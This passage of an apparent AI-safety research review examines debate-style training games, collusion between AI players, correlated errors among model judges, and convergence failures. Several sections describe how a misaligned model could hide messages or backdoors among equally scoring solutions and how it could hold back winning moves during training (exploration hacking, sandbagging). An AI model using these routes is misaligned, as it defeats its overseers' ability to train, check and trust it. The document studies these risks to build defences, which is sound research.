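Changing partners is an easy precaution against collusion. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired pricing policies that had trained separately, collusion broke down because each policy had adapted to its own training rival. Arslan and colleagues found that one permanent partner raised profits by 0.23, while about three raised them by 0.05, which may be no effect. Large groups, different roles and limited communication should also make collusion harder to sustain.

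People disagree about whether such measures would work on far more capable systems, and tests on pricing algorithms can't settle the question. Some expect systems that can predict one another's reasoning to find a way to cooperate whatever the rewards, even if they have never interacted. Others answer that collusion is fragile if it fails as soon as one system defects, and that developers can choose systems with little in common.

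### Mistakes that different models share

Training the players separately helps less against shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a larger set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A critic that shares the solver's wrong answer has no objection to raise, however large the reward for winning.

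Choosing a critic from another company helps only slightly. On the four-option questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered much more. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement rises from about 60% to 74%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that repeated samples from one model are nearly identical, and that different models still have substantially correlated errors. It also reports no clear effect of belonging to the same family, after allowing for ability and subject.

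Other tests point the same way:

| Test | Finding |
|---|---|
| Forecasts by models from three companies | Errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people |
| Rough numerical estimates by 15 models | Errors had a correlation of about 0.65 after limiting the effect of extreme cases |
| Questions on Colombian law | Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time |

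The forecasting figures come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) and the estimates from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging several judges removes the errors peculiar to each, but not the errors they all share.

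That 98.4% is also a reason for hope, because a debate lets the one dissenting model argue for its answer, whereas a vote discards that answer. The dissenting model can win if the judge can check its evidence. But the judge may share the majority's mistake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model adopts another model's wrong answer more readily if that answer matches its own pattern of errors.

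*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of favoritism in nine judges. Its similarity score compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

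Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two differed more. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. Usefully different critics may therefore become scarcer just as overseers come to depend on them. These studies mostly measure answers from models that weren't asked or trained to look for flaws. A critic trained to find errors might share fewer of the solver's blind spots, but the studies don't estimate how many fewer.

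### Solutions that score equally well

Two players can also do perfectly on everything the overseer checks and use the choices it doesn't check for something else. For example, a debater might make the winning argument every time but word it to carry a message to another copy of itself. Zero-sum rewards can't discourage this if every wording wins equally often.

Many tasks, such as writing a program, have many solutions that score equally well. A misaligned model can choose among them according to a second, secret reward, or use its choice as a code. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute called this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). If 1,024 programs all get full marks, the choice of one can carry 10 bits of information. Over a hundred such tasks, the model can send 1,000 bits without losing any reward.

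Their own example is a model that gives sound advice about which experiments to run but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is ordinary underperformance, because advice that pointed out the gap would score higher with any overseer able to recognise it. A clearer case is a program that passes every check but contains a very subtle security hole.

If the model chose among the good solutions at random, it could neither send messages nor favor a secret goal. But the model can easily earn a reward for randomness in useless ways, such as varying variable names. Another approach is to scramble each solution into $k$ random-looking bits and accept only solutions whose bits are all zero. The model then needs about $2^k$ attempts, or a million for $k=20$, so this approach can't remove the thousands of bits that a long program may leave free.

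The researchers instead propose a zero-sum game between two players, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice, who can't see the classifier, produces an output.
3. If the classifier passes her output, Alice wins.
4. If the classifier flags it, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the classifier passes.

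Bob doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful. Suppose four programs have equal scores and one of them has a backdoor. If Alice picks each program equally often, Bob's best classifier passes one and flags the other three, and he wins 75% of the time. If she picks the backdoored program 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, Bob passes one of the others and wins 90% of the time. Alice therefore does best by picking each program equally often, and Bob does best by choosing at random which one to pass. With unlimited computing power, this is the only equilibrium.

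The researchers derive a safety guarantee from an even spread by assuming that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar score. They conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs will be good. This step requires each bad output to have its own good partner. If one clean program has nine variants, each with a different backdoor, every bad program is close to a good one, but an even spread across all ten produces a bad program 90% of the time.

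A commenter objected even to a guaranteed half, pointing out that Bob can use reversed classifiers, which flag harmless outputs, to push a well-behaved Alice toward harmful ones. One of the researchers replied that classifiers concerned with safety would be a tiny share of those available. If harmful outputs are rare among the good solutions, an Alice who always behaves well is already close to an even spread. An Alice with a secret goal would struggle to serve that goal across many tasks. But the researcher doubted that the game could keep the total chance of harm low enough where a single failure is catastrophic.

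### Harms that nobody can explain

Debate is one way to expose hidden flaws, since a critic can earn reward by pointing them out. The same commenter noted that this fails when a harm is so subtle that people can't recognise it even after the best possible explanation. A harm might also consist of several steps that each look harmless alone.

The researchers answered that Bob's classifiers work indirectly, by forcing Alice to spread her choices over different solutions, so they don't have to explain anything. Some classifier still has to separate the harmful outputs from the others, and the researchers suggest using short prompts for this. A prompt flags a solution if a base model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from that kind of variety. But the game wouldn't catch a harm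 that no short prompt can pick out.

Bob may also share Alice's secret goal and avoid the classifiers that would expose her, so the game needs the same protection against collusion as any other. It also requires Alice to randomise well, which language models do poorly on their own. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six recent models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent that had learned a model's habits earned 16% to 56% more than it would have in equilibrium. When the models could use a randomiser, this gain was at most 14%. According to *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), alignment training makes models easier to exploit in such games. A randomiser is easy to use when there are two options, but much harder when the options are a vast set of programs that nobody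 can list.

The commenter preferred a KL penalty measured against people. A person takes over the model's work partway through and continues it, a second model learns to imitate such continuations, and the main model is penalized for departing from them. This directly discourages behavior that would be strange for a person, whereas the game only spreads behavior out. But it needs a steady supply of people able to do the work, and the researchers did not want to assume one would exist for systems that match or exceed human experts.

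One of the researchers described a test that would be convincing. Developers would train a model to imitate code with security holes, then train it on the game. The game would pass if the rate of security holes in the model's code returned to normal after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples. No one seems to have published such a test, or a comparison with either kind of penalty.

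## Whether training reaches the equilibrium that theory promises

A proof that every equilibrium of a game is informative doesn't apply to a model that never reached one. Training may stop too early, cycle, or converge to a point that isn't an equilibrium. Even with its theorems, prover-estimator debate needs separate evidence about how its players trained.

### What a debate safety case has to show

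A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the agent by debate and keep training it while it works in an offline datacentre. The argument rests on four claims:

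1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate from drifting much higher during deployment.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Theorems about debate mostly support claim 2. Claim 1 means that neither debater could earn noticeably more on average with any other policy. To defend it, a developer would need to prove that models of a feasible size can play the equilibrium, and show that training reached a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either debater. Buhl and colleagues suggest two signs that training has reached a local equilibrium. Reward has nearly stopped rising, and the outputs look roughly reasonable. The first sign is weak because reward also stops rising when training gets stuck.

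The hardest part is showing that the local equilibrium is close to a global one. Algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games that are small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is far too large for that. Gradient descent might settle on a poor local solution, or the arguments needed might be impractically long. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main danger, but they call this mostly a hunch and offer no evidence for it.

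### Models that avoid the winning move

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. For example, a debater might know a strong counterargument but avoid using it, so that training never reinforces it.

Suppose the debater uses that counterargument once in 10,000 debates, and GRPO compares eight debates at a time. After 1,000 groups, there is a 45% chance that the counterargument has never appeared. When all eight debates in a group earn the same reward, the group changes the model only through the KL penalty. Reward stays flat and the debates look sensible, so the run passes both checks for a local equilibrium even though a better strategy exists.

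Jang and colleagues fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen models to hold back on certain tasks. On one coding benchmark, such a model passed about 65% of the tests normally and about 20% when holding back. Reinforcement learning did not restore its performance, but training it directly on good solutions did so within about 100 steps. A monitor that saw only the model's outputs could distinguish it from weaker models that were not holding back. These countermeasures worked on models that reasoned openly about underperforming, so they might work less well on a model that hid its reasoning.

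The researchers conclude that current frontier models don't spontaneously engage in exploration hacking. That seems broadly right, but one of their results fits it poorly. When models found information about their training in files, a judge model classed 17.9% of responses as exploration hacking, even in the condition with the least information. Many models reasoned about the strategy without acting on it.

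Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards, but they don't yet know how to get them. Developers might train a separate model to predict the returns from further exploration, or use the best of many answers from a trusted model to estimate what exploration should have found. They could also freeze the first debater, Alice, and keep training the second, Bob. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, Buhl and colleagues would count this as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking.

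That test checks whether only one of the players can improve. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors, Alice always plays rock and Bob always plays paper. Further training can't improve Bob's play, so Alice's reward stays at −1, yet she could raise it to 1 by playing scissors. A better measure is the duality gap, which *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) defines as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. The gap is 2 here and would be 0 at a Nash equilibrium.

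Measuring the gap for real debaters requires training a challenger against each one in turn. Alice's challenger should preferably start from a different model, because a model that avoids winning moves in training might also avoid them in the test.

### A first attempt to train prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims and supplied the estimator's training labels. The estimator trained at every iteration, but the prover trained by GRPO with a KL penalty only at every fifth of up to 100 iterations, so it received about 20 updates.

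The prover's KL divergence from its starting policy stayed almost perfectly flat during training, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6. Runs with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models did no better, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a published transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drift away from the claims they should support, and the estimator gives each one a probability near 0.5.

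Guan and Hou describe these outcomes as strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or as collapse into "non-informative equilibria", but their data don't establish either. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should earn a positive reward. They also report no test for an equilibrium, which would check whether either player could gain by changing its strategy. They say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

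The transcript even suggests that the prover could have gained by challenging the estimator. Under the original protocol's payoffs, a prover that knows a subclaim is true can say that the estimator's 0.5 is too low and expect to earn up to 0.5 from the final judgement. A capable prover would do this, but this one may not have known which subclaims were true, or may have had too few training updates to learn to use that knowledge.

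It is also unclear whether the debates were uninformative, because Guan and Hou don't report accuracy on held-out questions or results for their two planned baselines. An estimator accuracy of 0.6 is hard to interpret, because an estimator that always answered "true" would score 0.6 if 60% of subclaims were true.

The experiment also departs from the theory by training the estimator to match the labels, whereas in the theorems the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, but they also list model size and computing power among its likely causes. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. They add that their debates were shallow, that nothing directly rewarded good subclaims, and that they never tested obfuscated arguments. Gradient training on debate doesn't always stall,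 since Kenton and colleagues' debate runs, which used a larger model and a simpler protocol, improved the solver.

Their plan for another attempt deals with one source of trouble at a time:

1. Use final subclaims that a program can check, and continue only once the labels are reliable.
2. Collect subclaims by prompting alone, measure whether they follow from their parent claims, and keep the coherent ones.
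3. Train the estimator on those until its probabilities are accurate on new subclaims.
4. Freeze the estimator and compare free-form subclaims with a fixed set of claim types.
5. Train both players again, with many estimator updates per prover update, a slower prover and a stronger KL penalty.
6. Test obfuscated arguments once training is stable.

The early steps make sense because a prover can't learn much from unreliable labels. Step 5 is more doubtful. A slower prover and a stronger penalty would help if the prover had been oscillating, but it had hardly changed.

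### Why two learners can circle each other

Even players that learn quickly may never converge. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analyses a game with payoff $\theta\phi$, in which one player controls the number $\theta$ and tries to lower the payoff, while the other controls $\phi$ and tries to raise it.

Let $\theta$ measure how much more a defender neglects role-play attacks than another kind, and let $\phi$ measure how much the attacker favors role-play over the other kind. If the defender neglects role-play, the attacker uses it more. The defender then learns to resist it and begins to neglect the other kind, so the attacker switches to that kind. The only equilibrium is $\theta=\phi=0$, where both players treat the two kinds equally.

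If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at once, the updates are

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\phi,\qquad \phi_{\text{new}}=\phi+\eta\theta.$$

Starting from $\theta=1$ and $\phi=0$ with a step size of $\eta=0.1$, the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Each step multiplies their squared distance from equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$, or 1.01, so they spiral outwards. The table shows their distance from equilibrium after 500 steps of size 0.1, except where noted. In the last row, a penalty on each player's squared distance from its starting point stands in for a KL penalty.

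| How the players update | Distance at the end | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 12.0 | Spirals outwards |
| Both at once, 5,000 steps of 0.01 | 1.28 | Spirals outwards slowly |
| In turn | About 1 | Keeps circling |
| In turn, averaged over all steps | 0.04 or less | Converges |
| Both at once, each looking one step ahead | 0.08 | Converges |
| Both at once, with a penalty of weight 0.1 | 0.13 | Settles 0.10 away |

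A lower learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. Having the players update in turn stops the outward drift, and averaging their play then cancels out the circling. Nan and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every option, the duality gap of averaged play with alternating updates shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. For simultaneous updates, the known rate is $1/\sqrt{T}$.

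Averaging is awkward for language models because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behavior. A developer could reproduce averaged play by picking a saved version of the model at random for each request. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) points out that most classical guarantees for self-play don't cover the latest version on its own.

### What a KL penalty adds

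A KL penalty can make the latest policy converge, but only if it is strong enough. In the example with simultaneous updates, its weight must be more than about half the step size. At a weight of 0.01, the players would still spiral outwards. If they updated in turn, any positive weight would lead to convergence, though a small one would do so slowly.

The penalty also makes the players settle away from the true equilibrium, as the last row shows. Resetting the reference to the current policy from time to time removes this bias. In the example, each reset cuts the remaining distance to about a tenth, provided the players settle between resets.

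*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared resetting the reference policy periodically with updating it as a running average of past policies. A reference that lags too far behind can pull a model back to an outdated, exploitable policy. At one pair of common settings with the same average lag, this happened in 10 of 40 runs with resets and in none with the running average, but the difference disappeared over the full range of settings.

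In some larger matrix games, pulling the policy too strongly toward the running average made it stop changing while an opponent could still exploit it. The same method without the pull came very close to equilibrium. A policy that has stopped changing may therefore be far from equilibrium, even in a game simple enough to solve exactly.

The reference policy can also determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) studied small zero-sum games with many equilibria of equal value. When the reference started at a chosen equilibrium and moved with training, play ended within 0.007 of that equilibrium on average, on a scale no longer than 1. A fixed reference that was not an equilibrium left the policy noticeably exploitable. Starting debaters from an honest reference model might favor an honest equilibrium,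 but Leal tested only a simple poker game and matrix games.

### Coming to rest in the wrong place

Two players can also stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose the first player controls $x$ and tries to lower $x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2$, while the second controls $y$ and tries to raise it. With small steps and equal learning rates, players that start near $x=y=0$ settle there. But when $x=0$, the second player's payoff is $\tfrac12y^2$, so $y=0$ is its worst choice. If the second player learns more than twice as fast as the first, the point becomes unstable.

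*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves a general version for zero-sum games. If a sufficiently regular resting point is stable at every ratio of learning rates above some threshold, it is a local Stackelberg equilibrium with the slower player as leader. The result is local, so it doesn't ensure that training gets near such a point. Unequal learning rates also don't stop the spiral in the $\theta\phi$ game.

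A slow player also doesn't automatically become the leader when the payoffs aren't opposed, because ordinary gradient steps ignore how the other player will respond. In the binary erasure channel, the prover learned slowly and the players still reached the good equilibrium, although a prover that led would have chosen to reveal nothing.

*The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) shows that each of these update rules can fail. Even in games almost as simple as $\theta\phi$, training can get drawn into a cycle that contains no resting point. The results also apply when the players take turns, look a step ahead or make several updates in a row. A developer therefore has to check whether the players reached an equilibrium, because the choice of training method doesn't guarantee it.

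### Telling the failures apart

The table lists typical patterns for a degenerate equilibrium, a reward for the wrong behavior, and training that stalls or cycles. A single row can mislead. For example, low policy drift alone doesn't prove that training stalled, because a model that starts at a degenerate equilibrium won't drift either. The last two rows are the most decisive, but they require extra training runs. Exploration hacking usually looks like stalled training. A player that is holding back may also show no gain when retrained, so the retraining test should include a challenger built from a different model.

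| Measurement | Degenerate equilibrium | Misdirected reward | Stalled or cycling training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy drift from the starting model | Rises, then levels off | Rises along with reward | Stays near zero, or keeps changing direction |
| Each side's win rate | Steady, and the same for right and wrong answers | One side may win almost always | Near its starting level, or swings back and forth |
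| Judge's accuracy against known answers | No better than without the play | Falls while reward rises | Near its starting level, or swings |
| Harmless requests answered | Few, while the attacker sends none that would expose this | Falls while the defender's reward rises | Near its starting level, or swings |
| Variety of attacks | Uninformative, because no attack gains anything | Shrinks to the tactic that pays best | Low from the start, or one tactic replaces another |
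| Gap between agreement and correctness | Large and steady if players share an uninformative answer | Widens as reward rises | Little changed, or swings |
| Retraining one player against frozen opponents | No gain | Any gain in reward brings no gain in accuracy | The player gains |
| Restarting from informative play | Players stay there | Players drift away | Players may drift or circle, although neither gains by leaving |
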